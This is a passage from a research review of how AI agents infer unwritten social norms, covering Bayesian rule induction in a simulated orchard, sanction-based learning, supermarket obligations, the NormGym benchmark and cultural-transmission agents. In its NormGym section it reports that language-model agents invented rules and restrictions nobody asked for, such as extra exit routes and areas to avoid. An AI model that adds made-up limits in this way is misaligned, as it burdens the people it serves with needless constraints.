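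Norms can conflict, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's program learns how much weight a demonstrator gives to each. In their test, a simulated agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 3-by-3 grid. One norm is to be in the top-left cell at all times. The other, G ¬badCell, is never to be in the cell between the two. Each norm has a cost that grows with the time spent breaking it, and the agent's path depends on how the weights compare:

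| Weight on avoiding the bad cell, relative to being in the good cell | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| **Below 1.82** | Goes straight through the bad cell |
| **1.82 to 9.5** | Tries to go round through the centre |
| **9.5 to 14** | Goes round by the far side |
| **Above 14** | Gives up on the good cell |

The program observed ten short runs by one agent from each of the four weight ranges. It found weights in the correct range all four times and matched the demonstrator's policy exactly in the first three.

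The inferred weights were less accurate. The first demonstrator gave both norms equal weight, but the program gave avoiding the bad cell only half the weight of the other norm. The best path in this grid goes through the bad cell under either weighting, so weights on norms are ambiguous in the same way as inferred rewards.

The program also needs a list of norms to start from. Its running time grows exponentially with the length of the list, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the program impractical for real systems.

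### An orchard with five rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program that works out which rules a group follows. The simulated world is an orchard beside a river. Agents earn 1 point for each apple and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty, so some agents have to spend time cleaning it. Each agent has a marked territory, which nothing physically protects, and an appearance that shows whether it is a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

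The formal setting is a *norm-augmented Markov game*. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov game, but also gives each agent beliefs about which norms everybody mostly follows and a penalty for breaking a norm. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus the expected penalty for any violations. For example, if an agent is 30% sure that a rule forbids eating an apple, and the penalty for breaking the rule is 1, an apple with an ordinary reward of 1 is worth 0.7 to that agent.

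The rules come in two forms. A *prohibition* forbids an action if it would have a particular result, such as moving to a cell that holds an apple and is in somebody else's territory. An *obligation* has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

Agents plan differently for prohibitions and obligations. Normally an agent plans how to collect apples, and counts each prohibited move as a loss of 1 point. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting apples and plans the most efficient way to fulfill it, still avoiding prohibited moves. If several obligations are waiting, it deals with them in order. This keeps the planning manageable, but an agent never prepares for an obligation in advance. For example, a cleaner won't stay near the river even if the river will soon need cleaning.

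An agent that is unsure of the rules can choose to follow only those it considers at least 95% likely. Alternatively, it can pick rules at random according to their probabilities, follow them for 10 or 15 steps, and pick again. The second method makes agents try rules they are unsure of.

### One update, step by step

A newcomer to the orchard assumes that all the other agents know the rules with certainty and follow the same set. This assumption may be false, since some of them could be learning too. But it lets the newcomer use evidence from every agent to infer a single set of rules, without working out what each agent believes.

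Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that the community has the rule "don't take a neighbour's apples". An agent passing a neighbour's tree will leave the apples alone 95% of the time if the rule exists, and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The newcomer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 each time an agent leaves the apples alone, and by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 each time an agent takes one.

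| Observations so far | Odds | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.111 | 10% |
| **One avoidance** | 0.211 | 17% |
| **Three avoidances** | 0.762 | 43% |
| **Five avoidances** | 2.75 | 73% |
| **Five avoidances, one violation** | 0.275 | 22% |

One violation cancels out between three and four avoidances. Without any violations, it would take nine avoidances to get past the 95% threshold.

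The avoidances are informative only because an agent without the rule would often have taken the apple. If the tree were so far out of the way that agents without the rule ignored it 90% of the time, five avoidances would raise the probability of the rule from 10% to just 13%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program gets these likelihoods from planning. It calculates each action's value under the rule and assumes that agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value), much as in maximum entropy IRL. In their settings, getting an apple adds 1 to an action's value and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. If later consequences are ignored, an agent would take the neighbour's apple 73% of the time without the rule and 50% of the time with it. An avoidance then multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.86, nearly the same as above, but a violation multiplies them by 0.68 instead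 of 0.1. After five avoidances and one violation, the rule's probability would be about 63% instead of 22%. With these settings, an occasional violation does little to lower the probability of a real rule, but the learner needs more evidence to reject a false one.

The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's list has 68 candidate rules, which can form 2⁶⁸ different sets, or about 300 billion billion. The program therefore updates the probability of each rule separately, as if that rule were the only one that might hold, and tracks only 68 probabilities.

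This shortcut counts some evidence twice. Suppose the list also includes "don't take a neighbour's apples where few others grow nearby", and all five avoidances happened at such a spot. Either rule would explain them. The program raises the probability of each rule to 73%, but a full calculation would give each about 45%, because evidence that one rule can explain is weaker evidence for the other.

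### Three hundred steps among experts

In the first experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. The newcomer gave every rule on the list a starting probability of 5%, and each run lasted 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a rule as learned once its probability reached 95%, and averaged the results over 13 runs:

| Part of the run completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
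|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the five real rules learned** | 25% | 57% | 79% | 83% |
| **Share of learned rules that were real** | 47% | 43% | 34% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had learned about four of the five rules and about nine false ones that nobody followed. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, the final figures were 57% and 6%, which again means about nine false rules. So the false rules seem to come mostly from the orchard or the program.

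Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two causes. One was the double counting among overlapping rules, such as rules about a river that is more than 30% or more than 40% polluted. The other was what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, newcomers often learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners kept pollution below that level and the newcomers never had a chance to see anybody move above it.

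The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, still giving it an average probability of only 40% after 300 steps. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence against the rule. People can usually tell whether someone is trying to pay, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that better learners should make this distinction too.

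The rules also helped the group. When the experienced agents followed all five, the total reward kept growing and few apple fields dried out. Without the rules, the fields dried out quickly. Cleaning made a large difference, while the prohibition on picking apples in sparse patches did little, perhaps because obeying it also meant giving up apples.

The newcomer's rules refer to apples, territory and dirt, so they should apply in an orchard with a different map, but all the experiments use the same map.

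### Passing rules on and making them up

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next asked whether rules could persist after the agents who first followed them died. Six agents of different ages lived in the orchard, two in each role, and three of the six already knew the rules. When an agent died, a novice with the same role replaced it and initially gave each rule a 5% probability.

The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone had to obey it, so a novice could learn it from five others at once. But even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as in the first experiment, the group did not reliably pass on obligations, and it eventually lost all the ones it had started with.

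One reason is that many obligations applied to a single role, so a novice had only one other agent to learn from. Another is that agents picked a new set of rules every 10 steps. Suppose a farmer who is 80% sure of the rule needs 30 steps to catch and pay a cleaner. The farmer has to pick the rule three times in a row, which happens only 51% of the time (0.8³). A novice who sees half of these attempts abandoned might end up 50% sure, and would then complete only one attempt in eight. The obligation could therefore disappear even though every agent wanted to follow the rules it believed in.

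In the last experiment, three agents started with no established rules. Each tried out rules at random and treated the others' behaviour as evidence of what the rules were. Within 300 steps, the agents agreed on some rules without any punishment. For example, if one agent happened to stand still when facing east, the others might conclude that this was required and do it too.

Many of the resulting rules were useless. "Don't move when facing east" seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs, and "don't move when the river is more than 60% polluted" in 8. (The published table lists these rates as 0.46% and 0.61%, but with 13 runs they must be fractions, not percentages.) A more useful rule, that egalitarians should clean the river, also emerged in 8. Agents incurred a penalty for breaking any rule they believed in, however pointless, which helped the useless ones persist. Different runs settled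 on different rules, just as separate runs of self-play can settle on driving on different sides of the road.

### Learning from punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use a different kind of evidence. Their agents can zap each other with a beam, and every zap is public. When one agent is close enough to zap another, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that sorts examples into categories, to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove, based on what the agent deciding whether to zap could see.

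The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes. If a few happen to punish the same behaviour early in training, the others join in, and a chance pattern becomes a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two games where agents could benefit from others' work without contributing, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average reward. Vinitsky and colleagues note that norms formed this way can also be arbitrary.

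These agents don't need a list of candidate rules, but the rule they learn exists only as a classifier's output, which is harder to read or restate than "don't take a neighbour's apples". Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars could learn local driving customs from a shared record of who honked at whom. But a honk can also be a warning, and a driver who doesn't honk may not have noticed what happened.

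Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than methods that learn from sanctions, such as that of Vinitsky and colleagues. They compare their 300 steps with the millions that earlier trial-and-error methods needed. But they didn't run the methods side by side, and their newcomer starts with a fairly accurate model of the orchard, a list that contains all the correct rules, and the goal of complying. It can also see everything that happens in the orchard. Agents that learn from sanctions have to discover both how to act and what the group disapproves of. The difference in experience is probably real, but it can't all be due to Bayesian inference, which also takes more computation per step.

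Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that punishment provides both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to follow it. A designer can build the motive to comply into a machine, so for machines the evidence may matter more. *NormGym* (2026) reports that seeing others comply hardly improved language-model agents' beliefs about a norm, so compliance seems to be particularly weak evidence for these agents.

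### Rules with a price, and rules that switch on and off

People sometimes break a rule for a good reason, such as speeding in an emergency. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) treats such a rule as a penalty that an agent can choose to accept. In the paper's grid worlds, an agent loses 4 points for each ordinary step and 50 for breaking a constraint. It should therefore take a detour of up to 12 extra steps to avoid a forbidden square, but cross the square if the detour is any longer.

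Their method assumes the learner knows the reward the agent would have without constraints. It uses maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward that explains the demonstrations, and takes the difference between the two rewards as the penalties. These can apply to a particular square, an action or a colour.

Glazier and colleagues counted how often the method inferred constraints that didn't exist, and these errors became rarer with more demonstrations. They deliberately didn't count the constraints it missed, because demonstrations can't show that a square is forbidden if no sensible path goes near it.

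For the transfer test, the learner first saw 50 demonstrations in one grid. Glazier and colleagues then moved the start, the goal, the coloured squares and the forbidden squares, and gave it 50 demonstrations in the new grid. Across 50 such grids, a learner that kept its old penalties learned faster and earned more reward than one that started from scratch. This is transfer to a new layout, but the old penalties were only a starting point, and the test doesn't show how the learner would have done without new demonstrations. The penalties on colours and actions were probably the useful ones, since a penalty on a particular square would usually be wrong once the forbidden squares had moved.

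Other norms apply only in certain circumstances. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a domestic robot that must consider privacy when it enters a bathroom but not when it enters a kitchen. In their main test, a robot waiter crossing a room to reach the kitchen should go to the nearest guest who wants something and avoid the others.

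With ten guests, each of whom either wants something or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contexts. Standard IRL would have to include the context in every state. Guo and colleagues instead learn a separate reward function for each norm, plus a neural network that weights these functions according to the current context. The number of reward functions grows in proportion to the number of guests.

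After training on 500 simulated demonstrations, the waiter behaved like the simulated expert. In a second task, a supply car had to help a marathon runner who stopped to rest and keep away from one who was just passing. With five supply points, the method learned to tell the two situations apart, while Bayesian IRL did not.

These tests changed who needed help and when, but kept the same map and the same kind of expert. The method also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context. That is reasonable for the weather, but less so for a waiter, since a guest who is brought a drink normally stops wanting one. The waiter's reward functions have one feature for each guest's position, so a party with an extra guest would need a new feature.

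### Obligations in a supermarket

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, infer obligations without a list of candidate norms. Their learner watches shoppers in a simulated supermarket. It treats an action as obligatory if every shopper it has seen in a given situation did the same thing. If they did different things, it treats all of those actions as permitted, and it treats any action it hasn't seen as forbidden.

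The demonstrators were programs that had learned by trial and error, with penalties for breaking the store's norms. In the first task, the learner watched 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets. It had to choose a move on 349 squares, but 278 of them had a single "obligatory" move, so it had little left to learn. It completed the task nearly every time from the start, while an ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 practice episodes to do well. A maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning program recovered a sensible reward for the same task but took about 50 hours.

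The learner also broke no norms while practising, which matters if the practice takes place among real people. On the full shopping task, an ordinary reinforcement learner could break more than 50 per episode early in training.

But most of these 278 moves are probably not obligations. The demonstrators took short routes because they lost a point for every step. A shopper who walks down a different aisle has done nothing wrong. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner classifies as obligatory may only be the best one. On those squares the method works just like behavioural cloning, because the learner has to copy the only action demonstrated there.

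A second algorithm looks for more general rules. It compares trips with different shopping lists, finds places that all of them passed through, and records what had changed between one such place and the next. From two trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Scheutz and Little write part of this as

F(O has basket ∧ F O paid)

where O means "it is obligatory that" and ∧ means "and". In plain words, at some point the shopper must have a basket, and at some point after that must have paid.

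This rule can be checked against the simulator's monitors, which cover 12 norms. One monitor detects shoppers who leave with food they haven't paid for, but none requires a shopper to take a basket or buy anything. The demonstrators always did both because the program that generated their tasks required it. The learner therefore combined one real norm with the steps of a shopping plan. A customer who carried a carton of milk to the checkout by hand would break the inferred rule without breaking any of the store's norms.

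Scheutz and Little didn't test either kind of rule in another supermarket. They expect the rules for individual squares to transfer poorly, since "go north from here" is useless in a store with a different layout. The general rules could work in any store that has baskets and checkouts, and the learner could then practise getting from one to the other. They suggest letting the learner watch shoppers in several stores, which would also help it drop rules that only reflect one store's layout. Watching more stores wouldn't remove the basket rule if shoppers took baskets in all of them.

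### Candidate rules and missing exceptions

Most of these methods depend on concepts that a person chose beforehand. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program can learn about territory because "not your property" is one of the properties it can put into a rule. It generated its 68 candidate rules by combining a few such properties and thresholds, with at most three in each.

If the group's real rule isn't on the list, the program may infer that there is no rule. Suppose people may take a neighbour's apples only when she is away. With the likelihoods from the worked example, five avoidances followed by two violations bring the probability of "don't take a neighbour's apples" to under 3%. A person might notice that both violations happened while the neighbour was out, but the program can't use that fact unless somebody has included whether she is home among the properties.

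Adding more properties helps, but it quickly increases the number of possible rules, including those that fit the data by accident. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could supply the starting probabilities. It might assign "don't take a neighbour's apples" a much higher probability than "don't move when facing east" before the program has any data on behaviour. This would probably remove many silly rules, but it could also make the program slow to learn a real local custom that looks silly to outsiders.

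In real scenes, the program has to recognise a neighbour, a queue or a payment before it can apply a rule about one. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, reviews about 15 years of research on identifying norms and finds no method that works from audio or video.

### Habit or obligation

Suppose there is no rule, but the neighbour's apples are sour, so agents leave them alone 95% of the time. A newcomer who doesn't know about the taste still assumes that agents without a rule would leave the apples alone only half the time. Five avoidances then raise the probability of the rule to 73%, as before. If the newcomer considers both a rule and sour apples as explanations, and gives them equal probability at the start, they remain equally likely no matter how many times agents avoid the apples.

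Bicchieri's example of brushing one's teeth raises the same problem. Alcaraz separates descriptive norms, which are patterns in what agents do, from injunctive norms, which others explicitly reinforce. Counting how often a behavior occurs can identify descriptive norms but can't show whether they are also injunctive. A learner that experiments can also find prohibitions that everyone obeys, such as the one against staring, but it has to break several rules in the process.

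Reactions to a violation help distinguish a rule from a taste. Suppose someone finally takes one of the sour apples and the agent next to him glares. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, and a glare is 50% likely when there is a rule but 5% likely when the apples are merely sour, the odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the rule. If nobody reacts, the odds become roughly 2 to 1 in favour of sour apples (0.95/0.5 = 1.9).

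A change in circumstances can provide similar evidence. If the neighbour moves away and her tree no longer belongs to anyone, agents who were respecting her property should start picking the apples, while agents who dislike the taste should still leave them.

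## Newcomers facing conventions they have never seen

A new employee at a care home soon learns where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten and may be different at another care home. *NormGym* tests whether an AI agent can learn such rules after it joins a community. The community's rule is new to the agent every time, so the agent has to transfer its ability to learn a rule.

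### A café with a hidden rule

The tests take place in simulated grid worlds, such as a café, a bank and a library. Six to ten agents move around, each wearing one of three shirt colours that show its social group. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving through a door. One hidden norm applies to everybody. The simulation lets agents break it, but a red X that everyone can see then appears on the agent for one step.

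There are 50 norms in four families:

| Family | Norms | What a permitted move depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| **Procedure** | 11 | How or when it acts | Agents may move only on odd-numbered turns |
| **Coordination** | 16 | Where the others are | The queue goes one step left, then straight away from the counter |
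| **Allocation** | 11 | Who gets a contested seat, door or area | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door |

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from. At each step, a language-model newcomer outputs its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The researchers then freeze the last guess and give the newcomer six tests per norm: three in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a building it hasn't seen. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. *Joint success* means completing both errands without violating the norm.

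### Why the rules are arbitrary

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human manners. If a model joined the back of a straight queue, it might have learned to do so from the other customers or from that text. It can't have learned from the text that this café's queue zigzags two cells to the right and back. A model that relies on ordinary customs will stand in the wrong place, so standing in the right place is much better evidence that it learned from the community.

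Real communities also have arbitrary rules, such as dress codes and greetings, which researchers call "silly rules". Communities may enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

Some of the 50 conventions are sillier than others. Anyone who sees a marked zone might naturally guess that nobody may enter it, which may be one reason the models did best on access norms. The test is harder than everyday life in one respect, because a real newcomer's general knowledge of manners usually helps.

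### Scores

The table shows joint success in percent. The figures for the four families are from the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
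| **Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models** | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm** | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| **Best human result** | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so it failed mostly by breaking the norm on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm, which suggests that its main difficulty was working out the norm.

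The table gives the best human result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The results show that people can learn most of the rules, but a typical person might well score below 88%.

Scores fell only slightly in new buildings. A newcomer that has correctly written down "leave through the left door" can apply that rule anywhere with a left door. Kasenberg and Scheutz claimed this advantage for explicit norms.

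The researchers also trained a standard reinforcement learner separately on each norm, for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version reached every goal in the café but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%. They then deducted 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, compared with a gain of 10 for reaching a goal. Joint success rose only to 8.0%, and the share of goals reached fell to 10.7%. The learner stood still on 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited.

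### Ignoring what happens to others

The language models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else get a red X, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. People taking the same test mostly said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own violations.

The models make poor use of strong evidence. In the orchard studied by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, nothing marked a violation, so a learner could only become gradually less sure of a false rule. In *NormGym*, every violation gets a red X, so a single unmarked move rules out every norm that would have forbidden it.

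In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. By step 96 it had seen other agents make 173 such moves without a red X, but it still held that belief. It revised the belief only when one of its own moves received a red X.

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving new evidence.

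Even correct guesses often came with invented rules. Claude Opus 5 frequently listed four or more rules, and 43% of all its rules had no basis in the norm or the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including its own. For one queue norm, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

Joint success hardly penalises this kind of mistake, because an agent that avoids extra squares breaks no norm and loses nothing if it still finishes within 100 steps. But a care robot that made the same mistake and avoided half the common room would be a nuisance.

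### Training on 33 norms and testing on 17

The large models had not been trained on any of the 50 norms. To see whether training could improve the general skill, the researchers separately fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, working within one family of norms at a time. For example, the model might train on "everyone must leave through the left door" and then have to discover that everyone must use the bottom door.

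They compared four exercises, and tested the results in the café:

| Exercise | Joint success on held-out norms |
|---|---|
| **No training** | 0.0% |
| **Pick the norm from a list** | 3.9% |
| **Choose a permitted action** | 2.0% |
| **Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm** | 0.0% |
| **Choose actions and judge moves** | 13.7% |

The 13.7% success rate is 7 successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. The model did learn the exercises. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9% on the held-out norms. But in the full test it had to form a hypothesis, act on it and revise it over 200 steps, and its guesses still barely changed when it watched others.

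### When the only sanction is silence

A red X is an unusually clear sanction. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested a much vaguer one. The newcomer, a small language model, discusses difficult exam questions with two other models. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble" or writing more than 400 words. Otherwise they send back "No response," which indicates that something was wrong with the message but not what it was.

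Newcomers could not learn the norm from a record of the last ten debates alone, even when a frontier model wrote the messages. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate step that revised each message before it was sent. One version edited the message to resemble those of the established members. Others first stated a suspected norm, and one of these also compared accepted messages with rejected ones. All the versions raised compliance considerably, but the results varied widely between types of norm.

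The established members could also have habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One newcomer described the norm as requiring all four. In general, systems that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits, and they kept copying them when the researchers penalised it. Paying attention to sanctions seemed to help somewhat.

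If every member always uses all four markers, a newcomer can tell the habits from the norm only by leaving out a marker and seeing whether anybody replies. Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who copy unnecessary actions less when those actions have another explanation or a drawback.

*NormGym* found less copying in a similar test. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the norms. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed that one door was forbidden. However, the test covered only norms that were easy for the model. The joint score could also miss some copying, because copying the pauses wouldn't have broken any norm, although the researchers also checked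 the model's stated beliefs.

### DeepMind's demonstrator and its follower

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already trained an agent to learn from a demonstrator within a single episode, without changing its network (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*). The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, repeatedly, in a simulated three-dimensional landscape. It gained 1 point for a correct sphere and lost 1 for a wrong one.

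The correct order of the spheres was random in each episode, and following it backwards earned just as much. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six. Having an expert who knew the order was much more useful than guessing.

To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared its scores in three conditions:

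transmission = ½ × (score with expert throughout − score alone) / expert's score + ½ × (score with expert for the first half − score alone) / expert's score

Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow might score 20 if the expert stays throughout, 10 if the expert leaves halfway, and 0 alone. Its transmission score is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that remembers the order perfectly also scores 20 when the expert leaves halfway, so its transmission score is 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a transmission score of 0.

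The training used ordinary reinforcement learning with five additions. Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Addition | How it works | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory** | A recurrent network stores what happened earlier in the episode | Scored zero |
| **Expert** | A scripted player demonstrates the order | Scored zero, because the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
| **Expert dropout** | The expert disappears and returns at random during training | Followed the expert but couldn't continue alone |
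| **Attention loss** | The agent also has to predict where the other player is | Scored zero, because the agent treated the expert as background noise |
| **Automatic domain randomisation** | The worlds become harder as the agent improves | Did much worse in complex worlds |

Removing the expert also removed the dropout and attention loss, which make no sense without one.

The last addition was to keep making the worlds harder, so that the agent continued to benefit from watching the expert. Without this, in a small, empty world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the expert and then to remember what it had seen. Later it learned to find the order of the spheres by experiment, and its transmission score fell back towards zero while its total score kept rising.

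### New worlds and a human demonstrator

For the tests with human demonstrations, a team member recorded routes through worlds the agent had never seen. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 preprint of the same work, reports a transmission score of 0.85 for four spheres in an empty world and a lower score for five. The agent kept going for several rounds of 900 steps after the demonstrator had left, although its training episodes lasted only two rounds.

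It also coped with many landscapes outside the range of its training. In those with both the roughest ground and the densest obstacles, it still followed the expert almost perfectly but couldn't remember the route.

Because the two directions were equally good, the agent's choice between them showed whether it was using the demonstration. In 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent copied an arbitrary choice, much like passing on the right, except that the other direction would have earned the same and no other player would have minded. The correct order isn't a convention in Lewis's sense either, since it would still earn points if everyone else did something different.

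When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied that too, and repeated it after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with experts who were nearly always right. They also can't tell whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path over the ground. Moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves would distinguish the two. All the human demonstrations came from one person, so the tests provide little evidence about how the agent would respond to demonstrations by other people.

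### Imperfect experts and harder worlds

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, addressed the first of these weaknesses by training agents with an expert that sometimes made mistakes. The expert was also visible less and less often, and by the final attempt the agent had to act alone. In the tests, the best agent of one generation became the demonstrator for the next. Over several generations, these agents did better than agents that learned in a single lifetime with the same total experience. To improve on its demonstrator, an agent has to depart from the demonstration at times, which the 2023 agent did not do when its expert was wrong.

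Two later studies reached different conclusions about learning by watching. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (a 2026 simulation study) had learners search for rewards in the presence of an expert. Becoming more likely to choose the expert's actions, or valuing those actions more highly, helped learners cope later with new reward locations and starting positions, without having to infer what the expert was thinking. The benefit was clearest for learners that built a model of their surroundings.

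Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, adapted DeepMind's transmission score to a game like Minecraft, in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The scores were about zero (−0.056 with standard training and −0.010 with an attention loss, both ±0.08). They conclude that agents trained with existing methods don't benefit from experts in such a demanding world.

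Their numbers can't really support this. The expert completed 15.84 achievements per episode, and an agent that never saw the expert completed 15.44. Even if watching had made the agent exactly as good as the expert, the transmission score would have been only 0.40/15.84, or about 0.03, which is well within the margin of error. A fair test would need an expert that far outperforms an agent that never saw it.

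In a separate experiment without experts, agents used crafting tables built by others more than 90% of the time. This wasn't necessarily learning, because an agent can use a table without knowing who built it or how.

### What a newcomer has to go on

These newcomers receive very different evidence:

| | What it can watch | What happens after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *NormGym* | Several agents, nearly all following the norm | An immediate red X and a loss of 20 points |
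| Wynn and colleagues | Messages between established members | No reply |
| Bhoopchand and colleagues | One expert, nearly always right in training | A loss of 1 point |
| Cook and colleagues | An imperfect expert, seen less and less often | A lower reward |

None of these newcomers can ask a question. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, a 2026 fine-tuning paper, trains language models through conversations with a teacher. A care robot could presumably get the same kind of help by asking a nurse where the queue starts.

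The grid worlds also make norms much easier to notice. The instructions in *NormGym* tell the newcomer that a norm may apply and what a red X means. In a care home, the newcomer would have to recognise a sigh or a raised eyebrow as disapproval, then work out who caused it and which of several recent actions was to blame. The disapproval might come an hour later, or never. The researchers acknowledge that real norms can change and overlap, and that real feedback is noisier.

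The other agents don't learn or change their habits when a newcomer arrives. DeepMind's human demonstrator was a recording that the agent couldn't bump into. Real people might slow down for a confused newcomer, give it some leeway in the first week, or start copying it.

Mistakes also have minor consequences in these worlds. The models learned most from their own violations, which only lost them points. In a care home, each such violation might disturb a resident.

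The new buildings in *NormGym* always have the same norm as the café, so a newcomer never has to decide how far a norm extends. In real life, the queue may bend left in a café but be straight at the bank next door. One way to test whether a newcomer can handle such differences would be to move it into a second community with a different norm, without announcing the change, and count how many violations occur before it abandons the first norm.

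## Language models trained on human choices

A language model first learns by predicting human writing. Its training text is split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If a story reads "they met in the corridor, and each stepped to the", training raises the probability of the word the writer used next. This is behavioural cloning applied to writing. A model can learn a great deal about human conduct this way, but only about conduct that people have described in writing.

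*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. If those texts record what people did in some situation and what happened next, the model learns to imitate their choices as well as their writing. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on the records of 160 psychology experiments and called the result Centaur.

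### Ten million choices in plain English

Binz and colleagues' dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, about 178 each. They rewrote every experiment by hand as ordinary text. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions first and then a line or two for each decision. In one, a participant choosing between slot machines B and C presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. Other participants choose between lotteries, remember letters, or guess the weather from tarot cards.

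Very little of this data is social. When a participant chooses between slot machines, nobody else has expectations about the choice, so most of the data contains no conventions in Lewis's sense. Binz and colleagues list social psychology and economic games among the subjects they still want to add. Centaur is relevant here mainly because they tested it on material with several degrees of unfamiliarity, which few studies of imitation do.

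They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and used a method called QLoRA that leaves the original model unchanged. Each layer of Llama multiplies its input X by large tables of numbers, W. QLoRA stores these tables in compressed form, freezes them, and adds a small correction, so that the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

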